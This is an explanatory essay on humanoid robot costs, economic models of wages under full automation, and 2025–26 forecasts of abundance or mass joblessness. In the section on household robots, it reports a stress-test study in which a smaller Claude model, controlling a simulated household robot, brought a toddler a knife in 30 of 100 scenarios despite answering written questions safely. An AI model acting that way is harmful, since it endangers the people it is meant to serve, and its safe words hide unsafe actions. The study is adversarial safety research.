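The 74% figure includes tasks that robots can do only in a place designed for them. Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks and found two in full commercial use and two in pilot projects. The other ten, including cooking simple meals and assembling furniture, had not got beyond the laboratory or narrow versions of the task. They did not choose the 14 to represent all physical work, so the two studies can both be right. But their results suggest that a task counted as feasible in Anthropic's index may still be far from a saleable product.

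Claude also rated tasks from written descriptions, which leave out much of what makes physical work difficult. "Load materials" could mean stacking identical boxes or pulling tangled pipes off a lorry. Frey and Osborne's ratings had a similar weakness, since nobody had checked them against machines at work. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored the same kind of task descriptions by how far AI could learn the work, using criteria such as how much data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Maintenance jobs were among the least exposed there too, which gives some support for the ranking of occupations, but agreement between two sets of ratings is weaker evidence than tests of actual robots.

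The 50-year record cannot show that robots caused the losses, because imports, computers and weaker unions also hurt men with little education in manual jobs. Robots may still have contributed to decades of decline, even if they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of tasks. That figure is low partly because it is based on job descriptions, which cover what people still do. Robots took over most spot welding on car bodies long ago, so it makes up little of the human work that remains. The 0.3% is therefore better understood as the share of remaining work that robots could profitably take over now than as a measure of what they have already done.

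### How fast costs could fall

The forecast of 40 years depends heavily on the assumption that prices fall by about 3% a year. After 40 years of that, a robot would cost about 30% of today's price. If total costs fell faster, robots would reach the same point much sooner:

| Yearly fall in the cost of robot work | Years until robots are cheaper for 10% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
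| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |

Humanoid prices have recently fallen much faster than 3% a year. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), by RethinkX, a group known for forecasting rapid disruption, reports that the cheapest full-size models now sell for well under $20,000. One leading manufacturer's average price was about $85,000 in 2023. But an average can fall just because a company starts selling smaller models, and a cheap robot may not be capable. In one demonstration, a $13,500 Unitree humanoid watering plants poured water on the leaves and the floor.

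A lower purchase price also reduces the cost of robot work less than the table might suggest. In the hourly example, even if the robot were free, its work would cost $18.75 per human-equivalent hour, only 25% less than before. Total costs could fall by 70% only if robots also became faster or needed much less supervision. Anthropic's forecast extrapolates prices alone, so it could understate how much the cost of robot work will fall. If robots doubled their pace, the cost of their work would halve, even without the savings from a 3% annual fall in price.

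Even a quick fall in price would not have a large effect at first. According to 최, Anthropic estimated that if robots became 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for tasks making up only 0.8% of working hours. Regulation and customers' preferences could delay adoption further. The 40-year figure is probably too long if robot software keeps improving at its recent pace, but no one can yet say by how much.

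### How soon humanoids might arrive

Software for robots improved unusually fast in the autumn of 2026. Playground combines several benchmarks into an index that measures the odds that a system will beat an older reference model. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. On tasks that require precision, they rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. The two leading systems, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were general-purpose models.

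A ninefold rise in odds does not mean that robots do nine times as much useful work. Playground also found that robots remained slow and that most tasks on real robots were still unsolved. But the gains came after Rivière and Denain's survey, and they are evidence against simply extrapolating the slow progress of the past 50 years.

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) expects humanoids to arrive earlier than most people assume and suggests that they may go first to homes. The cost of a household robot supports starting there. 1X offers its humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 or $500 a month. If Neo did chores each day that would take a person an hour, the rental would come to about $17 per hour of human work saved. Neo could take five hours over those chores, because nobody has to wait for it. It cannot yet do that much reliably on its own, and a published demonstration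 of it watering plants does not seem to have been autonomous.

Homes are also harder for robots than warehouses, since every home is different and people live there. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated household robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models almost always gave safe answers to written questions about the same situations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a real home.

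Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. In January 2026 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He and The Economist could both be right for a while if the first humanoids sell well but do only simple chores. Brooks will have been wrong if humanoids can cook in unfamiliar kitchens or repair a sink within ten years.

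Banks have published much larger forecasts for investors. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that manufacturers would ship about 250,000 humanoids in 2030, while Bank of America later predicted a million. From 13,000 in 2025, shipments would have to grow by about 80% a year to reach the lower figure and by almost 140% to reach the higher one. By comparison, the number of robots in American factories grew by about 24% a year between 1982 and 1990. Morgan Stanley expects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050 and a market worth more than $5 trillion, according to *Media Monitor*. These banks earn fees from share sales and trading, so they benefit when investors are excited about a new industry. The fourfold gap between the two forecasts for 2030 also shows how uncertain they are.

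Even the higher forecast for 2030 would have little effect on world employment. A humanoid that runs for 4,000 hours a year at 40% of human pace does 1,600 hours of human work, slightly less than a full-time employee does in a year. A million of them would do the work of about 900,000 people, or one in every 4,000 workers worldwide. The billion humanoids that Morgan Stanley forecasts, working at the same pace, would do the work of a quarter of today's workforce.

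## What happens to wages in economic models where machines can do all work

Nobody has observed full automation, so economists use models to work out what different assumptions about technology, saving and ownership imply for wages. Wages collapse in some of these models and keep rising in others.

### The wage ceiling

The cost rule from the first section limits the pay for any task that a machine can do:

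wage ≤ hourly cost of the machine ÷ machine's pace relative to a person

The humanoid in the previous section's example, at $10 an hour and 40% of human pace, sets a wage ceiling of $25 an hour. If it cost $8 an hour and worked twice as fast as a person, the ceiling would be $4. Workers can now avoid the ceiling by moving to tasks that machines do badly, but under full automation every task has a ceiling.

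A wage of $4 might still buy a lot, because machines would make most goods cheaper too. To see what happens to real pay, suppose that 100 people and a growing number of machines each produce $10 worth of goods an hour, at constant prices, and that any machine can do any job.

| Machines | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $10 | 50% |
| 900 | $10,000 | $10 | 10% |
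| 9,900 | $100,000 | $10 | 1% |

In this model, output grows fiftyfold and the labour share falls almost to zero, but the wage stays the same. In today's economy, extra machines usually raise wages because firms need people to work with them. The extra machines in the model run without workers, so their owners receive all the additional income.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose a machine can make 20 parts or cook 4 meals in an hour, while a person can make 5 parts or cook 2 meals. The machine is faster at both, but a person is half as fast at cooking and only a quarter as fast at making parts, so people have a comparative advantage in cooking. If the machine costs $2 an hour, it cooks a meal for 50 cents, so a person can earn up to $1 an hour cooking, compared with 50 cents making parts.

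Comparative advantage therefore shows people which job to choose, and there is always some wage at which hiring them is worthwhile, but that wage may not cover food and rent. If the law set a minimum wage of $10, nobody would hire the cook.

A common reply is that the machine's time is valuable because it could be doing something else. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the idea that a far more capable AI might still find it useful to trade with people, even if they were like ants to it. If machines were so scarce that an hour of their time was worth $40, the cook could earn up to $20. But this would protect wages only while machines stayed scarce, because at that price firms would build more of them until an hour of machine time cost little more than making and running the machine.

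### Young workers too poor to save

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) showed how better machines could make nearly every later generation poorer. In its model, people do unskilled work when young and invest half their wages in machines and in their own skills. When old, they live on the income from both. Machines can replace unskilled workers perfectly, but production still needs skilled workers.

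Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | At first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Total output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |

People who are old when the machines improve enjoy a boom. The young earn and save half as much as before, so the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with. In the end output is 25% higher than before the improvement, but each new generation is as badly off as if it had lost a fifth of its lifetime consumption. Sachs and Kotlikoff also showed that the government could make every generation better off by taxing part of the windfall and sharing it with the young.

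The fall in wages does not require perfect substitution. It happens when

elasticity between machines and unskilled workers > elasticity between their joint output and skilled workers ÷ skilled workers' share of income

An elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. In the example, skilled workers earn 40% of income and the elasticity on the right is 1, so unskilled wages fall if the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers is above 2.5.

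*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) studied robots that can produce goods without workers. When these robots improve, investors put money into them instead of equipment that people use, and wages fall. Young people are more likely to end up worse off if people save little. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots harm later generations while large ones help them, much as so-so automation is worse for workers than automation that cuts costs deeply.

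These results depend on who saves. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, objected that young wage earners do all the saving in these models, whereas most American wage earners live pay cheque to pay cheque. If wealthy people do most of the saving, a fall in wages need not reduce investment or start the downward spiral.

### New tasks and a slow recovery

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* is more hopeful because inventors in its model respond to wages. When automation makes labour cheap relative to capital, inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable and automating old ones less so. Under certain conditions, the labour share returns to its original level and wages rise in the long run. Berg and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the model what happens to wages during the transition.

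New tasks create work for people only if people are better suited to them than machines, at least for a while, and this may not be true under full automation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs only recombine old mental functions. Someone who writes instructions for an AI model has to define a goal, write, read the result and judge it, all of which people did before such models existed. A machine that could already do these things could do the new job as soon as it existed.

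In their own models, Berg and colleagues assume that the wealthy save and ordinary workers do not. They also separate robots from traditional capital, such as buildings. Robots replace people but make buildings more useful, so investors put up more buildings, which raises the demand for labour. The versions of the model differ in whether robots compete for all tasks, for some tasks, only with unskilled workers, or only in one part of the economy. Income per head rises by 30 to 240% in the long run, and inequality increases in every version. In the main version, real wages fall before they rise, and the recovery can easily take generations.

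The recovery fits Simon's argument from 1965, which holds only as long as production still needs workers.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh examined what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing. The tasks are complements, meaning that having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, just as extra tyres don't make up for a missing engine.

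The table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker, where one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one person. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
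| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation raises wages, because machines make the easy parts of the work abundant and only people can supply the rest. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks that are left, and an extra pair of hands there adds little. Labour stops being scarce when

share of tasks automated = capital ÷ (capital + labour)

With ten units of capital per worker, a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns once 10/11, or 91%, of tasks are automated, even though people still do the other 9%. With 100 units per worker, the threshold is 99%. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

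Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the race. Two use the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Tasks that only people can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% disappear each year, but they never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the tasks run out |
| Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
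| Many disappear quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Starting from the model's initial values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5 in a collapse, a drop of 64%, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

Even if tasks for people never run out, automating them too fast can hurt wages. With the same values, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run if 1% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, and by 18% if 9% are. If 15% are automated each year, investment can't keep up and wage growth drops to 6%. Wages collapse if more than 18% of the remaining tasks are automated each year.

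This is the exception Simon thought unlikely. The return on capital jumps from about 16% a year to 50% before depreciation. The households in the model are still better off because they all own capital as well as working, but a worker without capital would be poorer.

In another version of the model, workers differ in skill, and each can do tasks only up to a certain difficulty. As machines surpass one worker after another, a shrinking group of highly skilled people earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the amount a machine earns for its owner.

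### Wages and the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, measures workers by the computing power it would take to replace them. Once AGI exists and computing power is abundant, their wage can't exceed this limit:

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

If a unit of computing power earns $2 an hour and replacing an accountant takes ten units, an accountant earns at most $20 an hour. In this model, the value of a unit does not fall to zero as computing power grows, because computers can do all the work that growth requires and doubling their number can double output. Wages therefore level off while output keeps growing.

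Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" from "supplementary" work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more of it, or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work. Music may be supplementary, because an economy could keep growing with the same number of live concerts. In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

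Restrepo treats this only as a possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. If it happened, firms would leave such jobs to people because people were cheaper than the computers that could replace them, so pay would be below the ceiling.

Restrepo estimates the labour share using the computing power of the human brain, which researchers put at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the upper figure, eight billion brains could perform 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, the labour share could be no more than 0.8%.

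Yet Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose some of them set up a zone without AGI and worked as they used to. They would produce as much as before. If their total pay in the AGI economy were lower than that, moving them to the zone would raise output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers and, in the model, no other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage of 0.5 after the collapse also equals what people would earn without capital. Workers today earn more because they use machines and buildings, which a zone without AGI would have to rent in competition with the AGI economy. Restrepo's result therefore does not guarantee that wages will stay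 at today's level. It also applies to total wages, so some occupations could lose even if the total rose.

The ceiling on wages can rise if machines also do research. Restrepo's equations then imply that technology improves at the growth rate of computing power divided by a number that measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 30% a year and that number is 2, technology and wages grow by 15% a year and output by 45%. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, but workers become rich by today's standards within a generation. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse.

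### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's incomes depend far more on what they own than on their wages. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove a force that has limited inequality. When rich people invest in more hammers, there are too few workers to use them, so each hammer is worth less and each worker's labor is worth more. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as their numbers grew, so the return on capital would not have to fall.

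Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If income came only from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. They expect it would go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

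Poor countries could also stop catching up with rich ones. They have often grown quickly by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer attract investors if machines could do all work.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It could stop at 60 or 70%. To go all the way by accumulation, the return on capital has to stay above a threshold forever, however much capital there is:

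return on capital > depreciation + the return savers demand for waiting

Land or energy could become scarce and reduce the return on capital. Rapid progress also raises depreciation, since new chips make older ones less valuable. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the return is 50%, depreciation is 10% and savers demand 4%, so capital keeps growing. If machines lost 46% of their value every year, growth from capital accumulation would stop.

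Albrecht's objection is a good reason not to treat a labour share of zero as inevitable. It does less to weaken the worry about ownership, because a capital share of 70% would already be about twice today's. Albrecht also writes that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for people, but this does not follow, since machines were perfect substitutes in the example with 100 workers and the wage was still $10.

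### Demand for human service

People may want some services from a person even if a machine could provide them. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and full automation raises national income to 1,000. If people spend 10% of their income on human service and all of it goes to wages, workers earn 100, or two thirds more than before. If they spend only 1%, workers earn 10 from these jobs, a sixth of what they used to earn. Total pay could be somewhat higher in that case if machines set a floor under it, but demand for human service would do little to raise it.

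Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would be very strong. Few parents would choose a human doctor for their sick child if a machine were much better. The case is less clear for a concert or a funeral, where customers may be paying partly for a human's presence.

A government could also reserve tasks for people. When Korinek and Suh slowed automation to maximise wage growth in their 20-year scenario, the limit took effect around year 14 and wages kept rising instead of collapsing. The limit reduced output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy lost almost all the output it could have had.

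### Slow investment

Firms can't replace everyone as soon as AGI becomes possible, because they first have to build the computers and robots. Until they have enough, machine time is expensive and the wage ceiling stays high. Restrepo finds that if computing power is the limit throughout the transition, total wages rise smoothly, though some workers' pay falls for a time. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate each task, a discovery can suddenly cut the pay of a group of workers.

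Slow investment helps workers only if it delays the machines that would replace them. After that, workers need more investment in everything else. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages fall while firms build computers to take over a set of tasks. Wages rise again once the computers have taken over those tasks, because additional computers then make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

### Competition for land and energy

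Firms can build more robots, but they can't make more land, and some minerals and sources of energy are also limited. Economists call these fixed factors. If they receive 10% of income and machines can do everything else, Korinek and Suh's formula becomes

output = technology × (machines + people)^0.9 × land^0.1

If the combined number of machines and people grows tenfold, output grows about eightfold, but wages fall by 21% because each machine and person has less land to work with. Land rents also grow about eightfold, so an hour's wage rents only a tenth as much land as before. However cheap manufactured goods become, a living wage still has to cover the land people need for housing and food.

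Fixed factors also weaken the most hopeful of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Without them, wages rise forever if 1% of human tasks disappear each year. With a 10% share for fixed factors, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, although people still have tasks that machines can't do. Investment slows as land becomes the limiting factor, and automation outpaces it.

A 26% improvement in technology would cancel the 21% fall in wages. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm to workers. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5% and see few signs that it is rising, though they think it could approach 100% if robots and solar panels eventually cover the planet. Land is therefore more likely to hold wages down late in the process than at the start.

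### Whether production still needs people

The main difference between the hopeful and the bleak models is whether some essential work always remains that machines cannot do. In Korinek and Suh's model, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and unlimited machines, the highest possible wage is

highest wage = wage without machines ÷ (share of tasks left to people)²

If machines can do all but 10% of tasks, people could earn 100 times what they would earn without machines, and if machines can do all but 1%, 10,000 times. These gains require that the remaining tasks are essential and that investment keeps up. If machines can do every task, people earn only as much as they would without machines.

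Past evidence favours the hopeful side. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as it lowered the labour share. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the labour share if its elasticity of substitution with labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is a third, an elasticity between 1 and 3 lowers the labour share but raises wages, while an elasticity above 3 lowers both.

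But these estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most tasks, so they are weak evidence about economies in which machines can. Trammell and Patel accept that labour has been a bottleneck until now but expect AI to change that. Korinek and Suh argue for an eventual collapse on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing power, so the difficulty of human tasks is limited. This makes full automation possible in principle, but not necessarily soon or cheaply.

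Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse, because wages also rise at first in the models where they collapse. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where tasks are very poor substitutes, wages rise until machines do about 83% of the work, then fall by about 85% by the time machines do 91%.

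## 2025 and 2026: the forecasts of general prosperity and of mass joblessness

Elon Musk expects robots to do all the necessary work and make everyone rich. In economists' models, full automation also produces great wealth, but in most of them the machines' owners receive nearly all of it. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters argued about how soon machines could do most jobs and whether people would find other work. Fewer explained how people without wages would get a share of the wealth.

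### Musk's forecast

At an investment forum in late 2025, Musk predicted that work would become optional, something people do for pleasure, like sport or video games. money.ro's *Musk*, a Romanian round-up of his statements, reports that he expects this in 10 to 20 years. At Davos in January 2026, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, he reasoned that economic output is the number of robots multiplied by what the average robot produces. He expects robots to outnumber people and to produce so many goods and services that nobody will be able to think of anything else to ask for.

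Musk also said that abundance for all is incompatible with "work that has to be done", because if only some people can do a job, they won't produce enough for everyone. That may be true of a particular service, but other goods and services could still be plentiful. In Korinek and Suh's model, people earn the most when a few essential tasks still need them.

Musk calls the result "universal high income". Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that he used the phrase in a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Universal basic income, by contrast, is a regular payment to everyone that covers only basic needs. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, reports that Musk told a Chinese broadcaster in September 2026 that it was unclear whether money would "even matter in the future".

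Musk made his most specific forecast on 1 September 2026, at a meeting of G20 ministers. *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans* (Gomez, 2026) quotes him predicting "well over a billion humanoid robots" in ten years. *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (The Standard) reports that he expected each robot to be at least five times as productive as a person. Musk expected AI alone to add $20 trillion to $30 trillion to the world economy, and AI combined with robots to add perhaps ten times as much.

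Musk has a large personal stake in this forecast. One of the goals in his Tesla pay package, which could be worth $1 trillion, is to deliver a million humanoids. Fore also points out that Musk has made similar predictions for years and kept moving the date back.

### The arithmetic of a billion humanoids

Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Suppose they ship 100,000 in 2026, almost eight times as many. To reach a billion by the end of 2036, they would then have to multiply their shipments by about 2.4 every year for ten years:

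| Year | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 |
| 2028 | 570,000 |
| 2030 | 3.2 million |
| 2032 | 18 million |
| 2034 | 103 million |
| 2036 | 580 million |

By 2034 factories would be making more humanoids than cars and lorries combined, which now total a little over 90 million a year. More than 80% of the billion would be made in the last two years, so a one-year delay would leave only about 420 million in 2036. Musk's forecast implies growth of almost 140% a year, compared with 42% for smartphones, one of the fastest-spreading products in history, whose annual sales rose from about 120 million in 2007 to a billion in 2013.

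Robots might help to build robots, so past products may not be a reliable guide to how fast production can grow. But the makers of motors, magnets and batteries, and the mines that supply them, would also have to double their output for humanoids about every ten months.

The claim about productivity is easier to defend. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so a robot that worked at an ordinary human pace and never stopped would do the work of almost five people. Today's humanoids are so much slower that even one running 4,000 hours a year does slightly less work than one full-time employee.

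If Musk is right about both numbers, a billion humanoids would do the work of five billion people, while the world has about 3.6 billion workers. Total labour would rise to 2.4 times its present level, but output would not rise as much unless buildings, mines and power stations kept up. With a labour share of 60% and no other new capital, a standard production formula gives

output = 2.4^0.6 ≈ 1.7 times today's level

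That would be an extraordinary increase, but Musk's tenfold figure implies a far larger one of $200 trillion to $300 trillion, or about 1.7 to 2.6 times the present world economy.

### Whether displaced workers would find other jobs

At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk sounded much more like a conventional economist. "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," he said, citing the people who once did calculations by hand for banks and laboratories. Computers took over that work, and the people who would have done it now do other things.

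This is compatible with optional work if the first statement is about the next few years and the second about the long run. But the example doesn't support the long-run forecast. People who used to calculate interest could move to other jobs because computers could do very little else. If robots and AI can do every job better and more cheaply, they can do any new job too.

In *Robotize this*, Kapanadze (2026) defends the more conventional view. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, but the people who left found work in factories and services. Shipping containers cut the cost of loading a tonne of cargo from $5.86 to $0.16 and eliminated most dock work, but the growth of trade created jobs elsewhere. Kapanadze argues that a more productive society can always choose between consuming more and working less, and blames poor institutions when the gains are uneven. His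 examples are good evidence about machines that do one kind of work, such as the container, which could not also do the jobs that trade created.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, groups participants in this debate by when they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and by how strongly and quickly they expect the economy to create new jobs. The "excited" expect capable AI and plenty of new work. The "patient", including Acemoglu, think AI will spread more slowly. The "alarmed", including Korinek and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expect capable AI soon and doubt that new jobs will keep up. Carnegie lists David Autor among the excited, with an asterisk.

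In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal invited Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab to debate whether an "AI jobs apocalypse" was coming. Autor stressed that technology also complements people's work and creates new kinds of work, according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. Gimbel had argued in April that people should worry less about the final outcome than about the transition. "You're going to have a technological shock — how painful is it going to be?" she asked in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. The same article reports Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years, and the investor Vinod Khosla's prediction that it would replace 80% of all jobs by 2030.

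Gimbel's question matters even to someone who accepts Musk's long-run forecast. If abundance takes 20 years to arrive, a 50-year-old lorry driver who loses his job in the second year will spend the rest of his working life in the transition.

### Korinek's three scenarios

Part of Korinek's concern about the next few years is who receives the income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, models an economy in which AI takes over mental work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts American gross domestic product (GDP) under each of the working paper's scenarios, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026.

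| Scenario | GDP in January 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | |
| Modest change | $34.1 trillion | +2% |
| Substantial change | $36.3 trillion | +8% |
| Extreme change | $44.4 trillion | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, nearly one in five mental workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If the share has fallen that far by January 2030, workers as a group receive 45% of $44.4 trillion, or $20 trillion. Without AI they would receive 60% of $33.6 trillion, which is also about $20 trillion. Owners of capital would get nearly all of the extra $11 trillion.

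The scenarios may be too optimistic about people's chances of finding other work, because they leave out robots that do physical work. An office worker who loses a job to AI can, in principle, become a warehouse worker or a care assistant, but capable humanoids would compete for those jobs too. The Economist's editors made this point in a November 2026 article, which Jutarnji list reprinted in *Pripremite se, stižu roboti. Sve će se promijeniti* (2026). They argued that any discussion of AI and the economy is incomplete without general-purpose robots.

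### "We must act now"

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement in July 2026. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They named "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and asked for institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans".

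Fortune (2026) points out that the statement is neither a forecast nor a policy platform. This probably made it easier for people with different expectations to sign. It also limits what the number of signatures shows, because someone who gives mass joblessness a 5% chance could endorse the wording as readily as someone who thinks it likely. Still, the wording differs greatly from the 1966 Commission's view that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

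### The Senate estimate of jobs at risk

In October 2025, the Democratic staff of the US Senate's labour committee, who worked under Senator Bernie Sanders, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. They estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, or about 60% of all jobs. They put the share at 89% for fast-food and counter workers, 64% for accountants, 47% for lorry drivers and 40% for registered nurses. Their recommendations included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on robots.

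The staff got these percentages by asking ChatGPT how much of the work in each occupation machines could take over. Like Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings, the answers leave out costs and new jobs, and nobody checked them against machines at work. ChatGPT also learned from texts that include earlier forecasts of this kind, so its answers are not independent of them.

The figure for nurses shows how much such ratings can vary. In Anthropic's index of robot exposure, for which the model Claude rated tasks in a similar way, nurses were among the workers least exposed to robots. The two ratings don't contradict each other outright, because language models might still do some of a nurse's paperwork, but neither predicts how many nurses hospitals will need in 2035. Robots were also cheaper than people for only 0.3% of tasks in the index. The Senate number is therefore best read as a guess about what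 machines might be able to do in ten years, and it has little support as a forecast of job losses.

### Competition for energy, capital and land

In a November 2026 cover story, The Economist predicted that household humanoids would reach the American market in 5 to 15 years, according to PCH24.pl's *Za 5-15 lat na rynek wejdą domowe roboty?* (2026). The Economist expected many products to become much cheaper and a great many jobs to disappear, including service jobs that had long resisted automation. Companies would have less reason to move production abroad, since labour would be cheap everywhere. The magazine also thought some people might keep jobs supervising and repairing robots, or in work where customers want a human, such as playing in an orchestra.

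They warned that people might have to compete with robots for energy, capital and land as well as for work. The mechanism is the same as in Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed supply of land. If a company can earn more from a field by covering it with solar panels for its robots than a farmer or a family can pay for it, the company will outbid them.

Moving the robots would take a modest amount of energy. A humanoid that draws 500 watts for 20 hours a day uses 3,650 kilowatt-hours a year, about a third of what an American household uses. A billion of them would need around 12% of the electricity the world now generates. These figures exclude the electricity used by the computers that control the robots and the factories that build them, which may need much more.

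Musk said at Davos that electricity was the limiting factor for AI, because chip production was growing exponentially while the electricity supply outside China was growing by at most 4% a year. He also said that a 100-mile by 100-mile square of solar panels could power the entire United States. If he is right, land for energy is unlikely to be scarce at first, and high rents are a bigger concern in cities than in the desert. But grids and power stations would have to grow many times faster than they do now to keep up with his forecast for robots.

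### Ageing populations

Musk also argued at Davos that there are too few young people to look after the old. In Japan the number of people aged 15 to 64 has fallen from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million. When a workforce shrinks, robots can take over work without putting anyone out of a job.

Companies seem to respond to ageing by adopting robots. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In a 2021 study of Japanese nursing homes, Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that homes with robots, such as devices that help to lift residents, employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and found it easier to keep them. These robots assisted the staff, and a humanoid that could care for residents by itself might have a different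 effect.

Ageing is a good argument for many more robots, but not for Musk's billion robots, which would do the work of five billion people. According to United Nations projections, China's working-age population will shrink by more than 200 million by 2050, the largest fall of any country. Robots also don't solve the whole problem of ageing. Countries usually fund pensions with taxes on wages, so if robots replace the missing workers, the government has to raise that money from other sources.

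### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

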